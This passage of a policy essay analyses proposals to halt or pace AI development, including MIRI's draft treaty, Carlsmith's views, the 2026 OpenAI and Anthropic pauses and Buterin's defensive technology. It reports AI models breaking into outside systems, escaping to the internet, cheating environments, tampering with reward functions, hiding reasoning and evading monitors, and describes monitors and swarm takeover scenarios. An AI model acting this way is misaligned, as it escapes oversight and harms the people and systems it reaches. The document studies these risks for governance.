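| Owning chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

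These limits are strict. Sixteen H100s, which are specialised AI chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university lab. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times the maximum number of operations, and by 2025 about 30 models had used more than ten times the maximum. People could keep using existing systems under supervision, but nobody could train a successor to the largest ones.

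The draft also restricts research on better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. To check compliance, it combines inspectors and cameras in data centres, measurements of electricity use, protected channels for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections at a member's request, and the two powers' intelligence services. If anyone tries to build superintelligence anyway, members may impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities.

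Scher and colleagues intend the agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They leave the exact test open, but suggest it might include an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, a consensus that its methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to continue development. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

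The draft's terms are clearer about how a country leaves than about how the halt ends. Members would hold a review conference every three years. Fundamental changes would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could presumably block an end to the halt. Yet any member could withdraw on 12 months' notice. According to MIRI, the other members could use those months to ensure that the departing state does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence, and that state would have to cooperate. A state leaving because it wants to build superintelligence seems unlikely to cooperate. The draft would let the Council cap chip production to limit the damage in advance. It is also stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips, because a country might join, build up a supply chain and then withdraw.

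Scher and colleagues accept that the halt may not last as long as it needs to. They describe leaders who suspect a covert project and must weigh the risk that it succeeds against the risk of nullifying the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If the leaders nullified the agreement, the halt would end without meeting any of its conditions. Scher and colleagues thought the draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that advances in AI could weaken it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeat that warning in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026.

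Even people close to MIRI differ on whether to begin with smaller steps. Scher and colleagues propose reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against steps that merely keep a shutdown possible, because the situation is already out of control and may not become much clearer before it is too late. One technical reason for haste is that the draft mainly controls training. Once someone has trained a system that can do dangerous things in ordinary use, inspectors must also supervise its use, which is much harder. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing AIs were not obviously able to do much of the research needed for superintelligence. If that has changed, the draft's focus on training already leaves a gap.

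### One policy, two descriptions

Katzke and Bullock treat an indefinite moratorium as a full theory of victory, because the existential risk from AI stays negligible for as long as countries together prevent development beyond some threshold. People would still get large benefits from weaker systems. They admit that the strategy would require unprecedented coordination and tight control of computing power.

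Barnett and Scher name a 2024 comparison of governance strategies by Martin and co-authors as some of the earlier work most similar to theirs. Martin and co-authors describe a global moratorium with much the same mechanisms, but its main purpose is to buy time for alignment research, governance and defensive measures before going further. They write that it could make the world safer without guaranteeing complete existential security, and that some plans for a moratorium lead on to cooperative development under international rules. They favour a moratorium if alignment is very hard and advanced AI is close, but they think it would be the hardest of the three strategies they compare to get governments to adopt.

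Like Bostrom, they worry that chips would keep improving during the halt, making AI progress very rapid once it ended. The draft treaty's limits on chip research would reduce this danger, but would also make the permitted uses of AI more expensive than they would otherwise be.

The two accounts mostly agree about what governments would do, but differ over how long they would have to keep doing it. If a halt had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, to take an illustrative figure, it would have about an 82% chance of lasting ten years but only a 13% chance of lasting a hundred. Those odds might be good enough for Martin and co-authors, provided that people did the necessary work in the first ten years, but they would not be for Katzke and Bullock, who need the chance of collapse to be tiny from the start or to fall quickly, as in the survival model.

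### Leaving through a science of alignment

Most advocates hope to end the halt once researchers know how to align a superintelligence. MIRI's team is wary of having AI systems do this research. Early AGIs may not solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. People would also have to align the systems doing the research or get useful work out of them without being able to trust them. Barnett and Scher allow that AI might help during a long moratorium if there were strong reasons to trust it.

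Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers the same problem in a 2026 essay on capability restraint, the ability to slow, steer or stop AI development when safety requires it. He supports serious efforts at restraint and expects that survival will require some if alignment is hard. But human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so solving a hard problem without AI help might require a very long halt. He doubts that an international halt could last for decades, so he would let AI systems do alignment research during the halt and reserve enough computing power for them.

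Carlsmith also thinks it is misleading to picture one long pause in which researchers solve the problem for good. He would prefer rules that apply again at each new level of capability. A developer would have to show that its next step was safe enough before taking it, and regulators could adjust the standard, for example if unapproved projects were catching up. Under such rules, a halt would loosen gradually and might never formally end.

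The standard for each step depends on how dangerous it is to wait. Carlsmith thinks some advocates set it too high when they ask for something like a formal proof of safety, regardless of the rate of progress. He uses an ordinary death rate of 0.75% a year (about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people) and an existential risk from other sources of 0.1% a year. On those figures, another year's delay is worth it if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on whose interests count. He expects a halt to achieve that quite easily for some years, though perhaps not for decades. He thinks Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is much too high, but says he has not fully tracked down why their figures differ.

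Scher and colleagues agree that five years might reduce the risk substantially, and that world leaders should weigh the costs and benefits of pauses of different lengths. But they want a treaty that could last for decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is and leaders could always end a long halt early. Still, their suggested test requires a consensus about the methods, and Carlsmith's reasoning could favour going ahead without one.

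### Permitting the research that the time is for

A halt that bans everything is comparatively easy to describe, but it is much harder to design one that allows alignment research and can approve further development when it is safe. Carlsmith thinks this difficulty could be a serious obstacle to an agreement between rivals.

Within one country, the approval process could resemble aviation regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and manufacturers still compete. An AI company could likewise show a regulator evidence that a planned system was safe. The regulator's staff would see trade secrets, but the government could hire people with no stake in a competitor and punish anyone who leaked them.

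Now suppose the United States submits the same kind of evidence to an international body. The body's staff may have to study American algorithms in detail to judge it. Some staff members might be Chinese officials or secretly work for China, so the US government would assume that its secrets would leak. Besides ending the US lead, a leak from the approval process could aid unsafe development and shorten the halt, because any illicit project could apply the better algorithms to whatever chips it had hidden.

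The rivals could agree to share all their methods, but then the leading country would give up its advantage even though the agreement might later collapse. They could also approve nothing, but that would leave no way to end the halt and might make countries less willing to sign. Carlsmith mentions AI-assisted verification and more neutral inspectors as possible compromises, but does not claim that anyone has shown how to make them work.

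MIRI's draft mostly avoids this difficulty at first. It bans frontier training, and inspectors check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, so developers should have fewer valuable secrets to reveal. The difficulty returns when the halt is due to end, because a globally monitored development project would need the best methods available, and the United States and China would have to decide whether to show them to each other's experts.

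### Waiting for better researchers

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares instead recommend using the time to make people smart enough to solve alignment. They think the problem is solvable in principle, but too hard for even today's geniuses. Barnett and Scher also list human enhancement among the things to study during a long moratorium.

Carlsmith expects any method of enhancing biological brains to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop the technique and create people with enhanced minds, who would then have to do the research at the speed of a human brain. There would also be few of these people. The plan raises some of the same worries as AI, since people with superior abilities may also want power and may not share other people's values.

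Researchers could work faster if they ran as software, like the fifty uploads in Arbital's example. Carlsmith believes science is still quite far from copying a human brain faithfully enough to trust the copy as one would trust a person. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, so a large increase in effort could make a difference, and advanced AI could help even more. But the halt would then have to permit that AI and the computing power to run the copies. Carlsmith guesses that it would be quicker to develop AIs that can safely do alignment research, because brain research depends on slow physical experiments. Enhanced researchers may also eventually have to experiment on dangerous AI systems, and somebody would still have to decide when that was safe.

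### A halt with no exit

A permanent halt would need different enforcement from a temporary one. A commenter on Katzke and Bullock's proposal argued that controls on data centres might be enough for 10 or 20 years, but not indefinitely, because better algorithms let smaller computers do the same work. Eventually a home computer or a phone would be enough. Maintaining the halt would then mean securing, confiscating or destroying every computer and phone in the world, and preventing anyone from making new ones outside the control system.

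Another reader replied that this depends on whether algorithmic progress can continue indefinitely. If physical limits or law enforcement stopped it, governments would only have to control computers above a certain size. The commenter agreed that progress must stop somewhere, but thought most technical experts would expect it to continue until a single laptop could run a powerful model. Whether that was tolerable would depend on how well the world could defend itself against such a model.

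On recent trends, even 10 years looks optimistic for controls on data centres alone. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that continued, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. After ten years, or 15 halvings, a job that needs 33,000 chips today would need one. Scher and colleagues use a similar rate, a threefold drop each year. To give the same protection under that rate, the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one chip after about two and a half years, and to an ordinary home computer a year or two later.

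Progress would probably slow during a halt, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Barnett and Scher add that new ideas may become harder to find. But Scher and colleagues do not want to rely on a slowdown, because a single invention can be worth years of ordinary progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary computing about sevenfold, which is around two years' progress at the usual rate. A quite different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could keep track of the research through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

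How much policing a halt needs also depends on how much its members want to cheat. In Carlsmith's example, each of two countries believes that the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If one expects the other to rush, it has a reason to rush too. But if it expects the other to wait, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and the power it would gain if humanity survived may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. However, a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless.

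Even willing governments need assurance that the other side has stopped, and research is easier to hide than a data centre. Carlsmith compares the problem to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective means of verification, so the Soviet Union could run a huge secret weapons programme for years. If each power suspects the other of working on better algorithms, it may do the same in secret, and that race limits how long the halt can last. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of maintaining limits on computing power for at least a few years, perhaps much longer. He considers the difficulty of restricting research a serious and potentially fatal barrier to a halt of several decades.

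Enough surveillance might overcome that barrier, but Carlsmith finds the necessary system itself very frightening. Institutions strong enough to restrain the United States and China might be open to abuse, and a badly designed halt could let authoritarian countries catch up with democratic ones. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse parts of their agreement, but argue that racing ahead is worse because one to ten people might then control an aligned superintelligence. This is a strong argument for a halt that gives the world time to build better institutions, but a weaker one for keeping the surveillance forever.

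In 2023, Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) argued against an indefinite pause. He thought one was a realistic possibility, and that campaigning for a pause in general terms could make an indefinite one more likely. He expected it to be substantially worse than a brief pause and probably to do more harm than good. His objection applies most strongly to Katzke and Bullock's moratorium. It also applies to MIRI's draft, because somebody could always deny that the necessary consensus on alignment had arrived.

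Carlsmith agrees that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and says that permanently losing the benefits in a costly non-failure could be catastrophic. Anthony Aguirre, who campaigns against building superintelligence, hopes to avoid much of that loss by developing "tool AI", which would not combine generality, autonomy and high capability in one system. Carlsmith expects that people will have to give up more of the benefits than Aguirre hopes. Unlike Matthew Barnett, he doubts that a permanent halt is possible, because any real one will have too many gaps. He therefore still sees a global pause as only a waystation, and the step after it has to allow further progress on safety.

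## The company pauses of 2026 and the call for one or two more years

A company can pause without waiting for a treaty. In 2026 two of the leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily stopped parts of their work several times. These pauses were mostly short and much narrower than the worldwide halt that MIRI's team wants. But they happened, so they show what people did with a little extra time and how they decided the pauses were over.

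Most of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning (RL). Developers first pretrain a model on enormous amounts of data. Later, in RL, the model attempts tasks and training rewards success. Each task comes in an "environment", which includes the software the task runs in and a way to score the model's attempt. During RL, models can often run code and use other tools, so a model that misbehaves may do real damage.

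In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. OpenAI also had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to attack well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe most of the pauses below, and news reports cover the two latest.

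| Company and time | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Flawed environments appeared faster than staff could check them | Changes to the environments used in RL | About a month | Each repaired environment passes a new review |
| OpenAI, summer | Break-ins by its agents | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
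| OpenAI, summer | The break-ins and the evidence about Astra | The largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | More evidence of alignment, and tested safeguards |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins by its models | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Over by 31 August | Testers adopt new precautions |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins by its models | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some | A monitor that blocks escape attempts, and manual review in some cases |
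| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Repairs to newly found flaws |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Higher safety and security standards |

For OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses, the last column lists what the company says it did before resuming, which is not quite the same as a condition set in advance.

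### How the work resumed

After the July break-ins, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then decided job by job what could safely restart. It separated risky jobs from the internet and from one another. It also installed detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every small piece of text the model processes or produces. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. The monitoring will continue, so the two-week pause led to a lasting change in how the company works as well as a delay.

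The largest run is a harder case. On 18 August OpenAI said it would use smaller training runs and tests to gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. It restarted the run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but these concern the training environment more than the model.

The same post does contain some evidence about behaviour. OpenAI gave models very hard security tasks along with a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it is only indirect evidence about future versions of Astra, which the paused run was meant to produce. In late September OpenAI halted the rollout of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns among its researchers, according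 to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

By then OpenAI had already paused again. About three weeks after the big run restarted, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

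The summer's repairs had evidently left gaps, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the autumn's repairs had closed them all. Later in October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this.

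Anthropic's April freeze had the clearest exit condition. Some RL environments allowed a model to earn rewards by cheating, and some training runs had accidentally used models' written reasoning, which may teach models to hide their reasoning. For about a month, Anthropic allowed no changes to its environments while it rebuilt the system for checking them. It flagged and removed more than 10% of them, and put each one back only after fixing it, however long that took. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in use.

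To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that models could cheat in. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. Anthropic's public models did nothing as bad in the same cybersecurity simulations. This is good evidence that cleaning up environments matters. But it doesn't show how much the freeze reduced the risk, because even without the freeze Anthropic would not have trained its products only on the worst environments it could find.

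Also in the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet exit criteria before returning to its usual work, and by early summer most had. Although these criteria were strict, Anthropic overlooked tests run by outside organisations, where the break-ins it disclosed in July took place.

Before Anthropic let the outside tests resume, it asked testers to isolate their systems by default, check the isolation before every test and monitor the model in real time. A competent team can adopt these sensible precautions in weeks, and most of the work done in all these pauses was of this kind. Finding out whether a much more capable model will try to escape is a research problem that nobody expects to solve in 11 days.

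In the survival model, where research cuts a 30% transition risk by 15% a year, two weeks of research lowers the risk to 29.8%. Even at the 70% annual rate that Bostrom assumes for the most productive months, the risk would fall only to 28.6%. A year at the 15% rate would lower it to 25.5%, and two years to 21.7%. The model leaves out the benefit of preventing a particular accident, which may be the best reason for a short pause.

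The pauses may have delayed dangerous AI by less than their own length. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pauses had delayed Astra's release by some weeks. But a company can prepare other work while one kind of training is on hold, and both companies continued to release frontier models through the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it announced its delay, as the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) points out.

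### What the extra year or two is for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asks for much more time. He thinks that if slowing down bought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and developers used it to advance alignment, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly. He wrote in September for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which had made progress much faster since the summer, and OpenAI's agents had acted together in the July attack, even sacrificing themselves for the group. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. If that timeline is right, an extra year would at least double the time available to prevent such a takeover.

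Amodei thought the pause some people demanded in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone much or act coherently on their own, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show many of the problems that researchers need to understand. This is the earlier argument that extra time is worth more late in AI development than early, now made by someone who thinks the late period has begun. It would be more convincing with an estimate of how fast alignment research is progressing, since the value of an extra year depends heavily on that.

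He would spend the time on more careful engineering, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and longer testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants the public to have time to decide how society should use AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already given a related reason in July, when he said developers might have to slow down so that society could "harden" against new capabilities, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports.

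Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models rather than halt, but take enough time to align and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. This resembles Carlsmith's idea of rules that apply again at each new level of capability. Amodei hopes to reach roughly what Carlsmith calls victory, with the dangers avoided and the benefits secured, but none of his three steps would be an end state. They would control how fast developers move and let others check on them. The extra time would run out when models reached critical capabilities, whether or not alignment was ready.

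### Who else would have to slow down

Anthropic can take only the first of the three steps by itself, which is to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. It has committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but their presence does not buy an extra year. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei says that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

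His own figures show why the later steps matter. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he said in November that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. If the whole American industry stopped for six weeks while China carried on, it would lose 12% to 23% of that lead. An extra year would use up all of it, whether the Americans stopped completely for one year or worked at half speed for two.

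Amodei wants to keep the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and by stopping Chinese companies from stealing American models or training on their outputs. To work, these measures would have to slow China about as much as pacing slowed the United States. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is less worried about China catching up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he argues that the American lead is larger than Amodei thinks, partly because he doubts that Chinese developers would push the frontier much further on their own.

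An earlier, milder request came in July, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The text published in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) refers specifically to "automated AI development" and to an international effort.

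The letter has much in common with Barnett and Scher's Off Switch. People can support it without agreeing that the time to slow down has come, which probably helps explain why so many signed. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes OpenAI's statement of support, in which the company expected a need to slow down only "at some point in the future". The argument for preparing early is that companies and governments cannot invent a way to coordinate in the middle of an emergency. But the tools would buy no time until someone used them, and Amodei's September essay differs from the letter mainly in that he calls for the slowdown to begin.

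Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, endorsed the essay. But he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model reduces misuse but does much less about a model that misbehaves inside the company, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer incidents both happened during testing.

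At the August briefing on OpenAI's pause, the company's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, described "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar systems that others will build, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company under that pressure may be willing to stop for repairs, but it will find a year-long pause much harder to justify unless its rivals stop too.

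US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. He answered Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On that view, an extra year would mostly help a competitor. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times also objected, calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for chip restrictions makes it easy to convince people in China of that reading, even though he also wants cooperation on safety.

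Congress may be more receptive. Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thinks they could push an AI bill through, though the White House might resist it.

### A condition for going ahead

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it develops more dangerous models, Anthropic used to promise not to go ahead unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. The company dropped that requirement in February 2026. It now promises to be more open about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It will delay development only if it considers itself the leader in AI and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant, according to Security Careers Help, a website that summarised a report in *Time*.

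Larsen's worry that a cautious company's pause may only help a less careful one is a reasonable argument for the change. But when several companies are only a few months apart, each can believe that another is ahead, so none of them has to stop. Under the old rule, the company could also resume once it could give the guarantee, while the new wording covers when to delay but leaves the end of the delay open. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, but a company can miss a goal and continue.

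Despite the weaker pledge, Anthropic chose a longer delay in November than any pause it had made after an incident. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that pretraining of the company's next model would start in January instead of November. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and said it had already fixed over 18,000 security problems. Its share price rose 5% that day, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not see the six-week delay as a disaster.

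Amodei still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely or how he would find out if he were wrong. He wants Amodei to offer a much better safety case.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a developer had to make one before each large training run, it could not start the run until the argument was good enough. A pause would then have an exit condition that people could examine beforehand. OpenAI's promise of more evidence in August had no such condition, because OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough.

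The temptation test shows why the amount matters. If a model made no attempt to cheat in 100 such tests, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3%. Anthropic checked 141,000 test runs for past incidents, and a 3% rate across that many runs would mean more than 4,000 attempts. A serious safety case would have to state what rate was acceptable, how many tests had ruled out a higher one, and why anyone should expect the model to behave the same way outside the tests.

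Amodei's proposed legislation includes something close to this. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, licensed outsiders or government agencies would test the model, and regulators could block its training or use if the risk was unacceptable. He would also limit the use of the most advanced models to improve their successors. These rules would apply whether or not a company thought it was leading, which would fix the main weakness of Anthropic's current pledge.

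Somebody would still have to judge the evidence. Mowshowitz supports independent audits but doubts anyone yet knows how to write requirements that a determined company could not game. He hopes evaluators inside the companies can help, but finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have not given them the full access the companies promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

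## Defensive technology

Altman's hope that society could "harden" while developers slow down requires someone to do that work. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a detailed proposal for it, which he first set out in 2023 and defended against critics in *d/acc* (2025). The "d" stands mainly for defence, decentralization and democracy, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants people to speed up the development of technologies that help them protect themselves, so that these are in place before dangerous technologies arrive.

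Bostrom had already argued in 2002 that the order in which technologies are developed matters, and in 2022 researchers including Jonas Sandbrink and Anders Sandberg developed the idea under the name differential technology development. Buterin's emphasis is political. Where attack is easy, he expects constant danger until somebody strong takes charge and offers protection. He would rather have defences that work without a protector, partly because the protector may turn out to be a threat.

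### What to build first

Buterin sorts defences into four areas:

| Area | Examples | How they help the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Power, internet access and supplies that do not depend on long supply chains | People can survive an attack that cuts them off |
| Biological | Air filters, ultraviolet light, rapid tests, vaccines that any modern clinic can make | Filters and lamps slow diseases that nobody has identified yet |
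| Cyber | Mathematical proofs that code is correct, and walls between programs | Attackers cannot use a flaw that does not exist, or get far with one that does |
| Information | Crowd-written corrections on social media, prediction markets, a personal AI that spots scams | People can judge claims without a censor |

None of these is much use as a weapon. Many also take years to install, so people have to start well before they need them.

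Buterin illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Air filters are already common, so the virus spreads slowly. Within a day or so of scientists sequencing the virus, owners of pocket air testers download an update that recognises it. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out within two months without any government orders. Twenty years earlier, the same disease might have been five times worse than Covid.

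He is optimistic partly because people have often used new technology to repair the damage done by old technology, as with London's smog and the ozone layer. He stresses that this took deliberate effort. A critic replied that people had lived with those problems for years before they solved them, whereas superintelligence might allow only one attempt. The critic's point is a good reason to build defences in advance, but it also means the historical examples offer little support for the plan, since in each the damage came first.

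### Slowing AI when there is little time

The objection Buterin found most compelling was that defenses might not be ready in time. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, nobody will have filtered the world's air or secured its software by then, so people must also slow down the dangerous technology. He offered no particular way to do this in 2023, but suggested two in 2025.

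The milder one is legal liability for harm done with AI. He would hold users liable first, but also the companies that build AI or offer it as a service, since many users could never pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to do great harm. A power company, for example, would then have a strong reason to secure its computers before an attack. Such liability might slow AI development only a little, but it would speed up work on defences.

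If Buterin became convinced that this was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. All the chips would use the same signatures, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. Buterin considers armies the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

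At the rate of algorithmic progress that Carlsmith cites, better algorithms would take a little over two years to make up for a 90% cut in computing power, so the delay could plausibly last as long as Buterin wants. He says, without giving evidence, that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Larsen and colleagues suggested a much smaller factor, 5 to 10, for a year with AI assistants.

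Buterin calls both measures "only temporary stopgaps", because he thinks what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. Five years may be too soon, since at Carlsmith's rate a job that needs 100,000 chips now would still need about 550 by then, though better chips would reduce the number further. But Buterin's conclusion that people need "something more stable to buy time for" does not depend on the exact date. In his plan, slowing AI gives the world time to build defences, and the defences are what finally make it safe.

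### A window of four to seven months

A defender may be safe only because attackers do not have the latest tools yet, and this safety ends when they get them. Defensive technology could be an end state only if its advantage lasts, meaning that the defender would still win if both sides had the same tools. Good encryption gives defenders this kind of advantage, since a message can stay secret even from an eavesdropper with equally good mathematicians.

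For AI misuse, one can estimate the head start from the gap between closed models, which companies keep on their own computers and can restrict, and open models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that two leading Chinese open models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. In 2025, AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this kind of gap an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society can prepare for a capability before it becomes widely available.

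Suppose a new closed model can find a type of software flaw that earlier tools missed. Defenders have to get access to the model, run it on the software that matters and discard the false alarms. For each real flaw, somebody has to write a repair and check that it does not break anything else. Then the owners of the affected machines have to install it. OpenAI finished its September repairs in 11 days partly because it controlled all the machines. A hospital or a water company has to wait for its suppliers and then find a time when it can switch the equipment off.

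In the illustrative figures below, defenders first spend a fixed time finding and repairing the flaws, and then the number of unrepaired machines halves in each period.

| Window | Finding and repairing | Time for half the remaining machines to get the repair | Machines still exposed when the window closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 1 month | 25% |
| 7 months | 2 months | 1 month | 3% |
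| 4 months | Half a month | 1 month | 9% |
| 4 months | 2 months | Half a month | 6% |
| 4 months | 2 months | 1 year | 89% |

Three extra months help a lot when owners install repairs quickly. AI can probably help most with finding and repairing flaws, but halving the installation time would protect more machines than cutting that work from two months to two weeks. For equipment that is slow to be updated, such as the controllers in an old factory, a few extra months achieve almost nothing. Even leaving 3% of machines exposed may be too many if an attacker can search for the weakest ones and one of them runs a power station.

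If another model arrives four months later and finds another type of flaw, defenders have to start again. In the last row of the table, 89% of machines would be exposed to the second flaw when its window closed, and 71% would still have the first. The windows are also less dependable than the averages suggest. A thief who copies a closed model ends its window at once, and a company that takes two months to give defenders access uses up half of a four-month window. Giving defenders access before the public release would lengthen the window.

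A company pause would give defenders a chance to clear the backlog, because no new window would open until the company resumed. The current window would still close on time, because the pause would not stop open models from catching up with what closed models can already do. To lengthen that window as well, governments would need a halt that also covers the developers of open models.

### Can defence stay ahead?

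Katzke and Bullock include defensive acceleration among their theories of victory. They argue that if AI development could be arranged so that defence stayed ahead of attack indefinitely, the existential risk from AI might become negligible. People would also keep their options open, because they would only have to postpone an offensive technology until its defences were ready, rather than give it up permanently. In the survival model, such defence would keep lowering the yearly hazard, whereas a series of short windows only holds it down.

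Katzke and Bullock are less confident that this strategy can be carried out. Private companies do most AI development, and they build what sells. Governments could pay for defensive research and ban some offensive technologies, but it is not always clear in advance whether a technology will be offensive or defensive. If the strategy requires other countries to slow their development of offensive AI, it faces the same difficulty as a moratorium. They conclude that it might work better as a complement to another strategy, such as a moratorium, than on its own.

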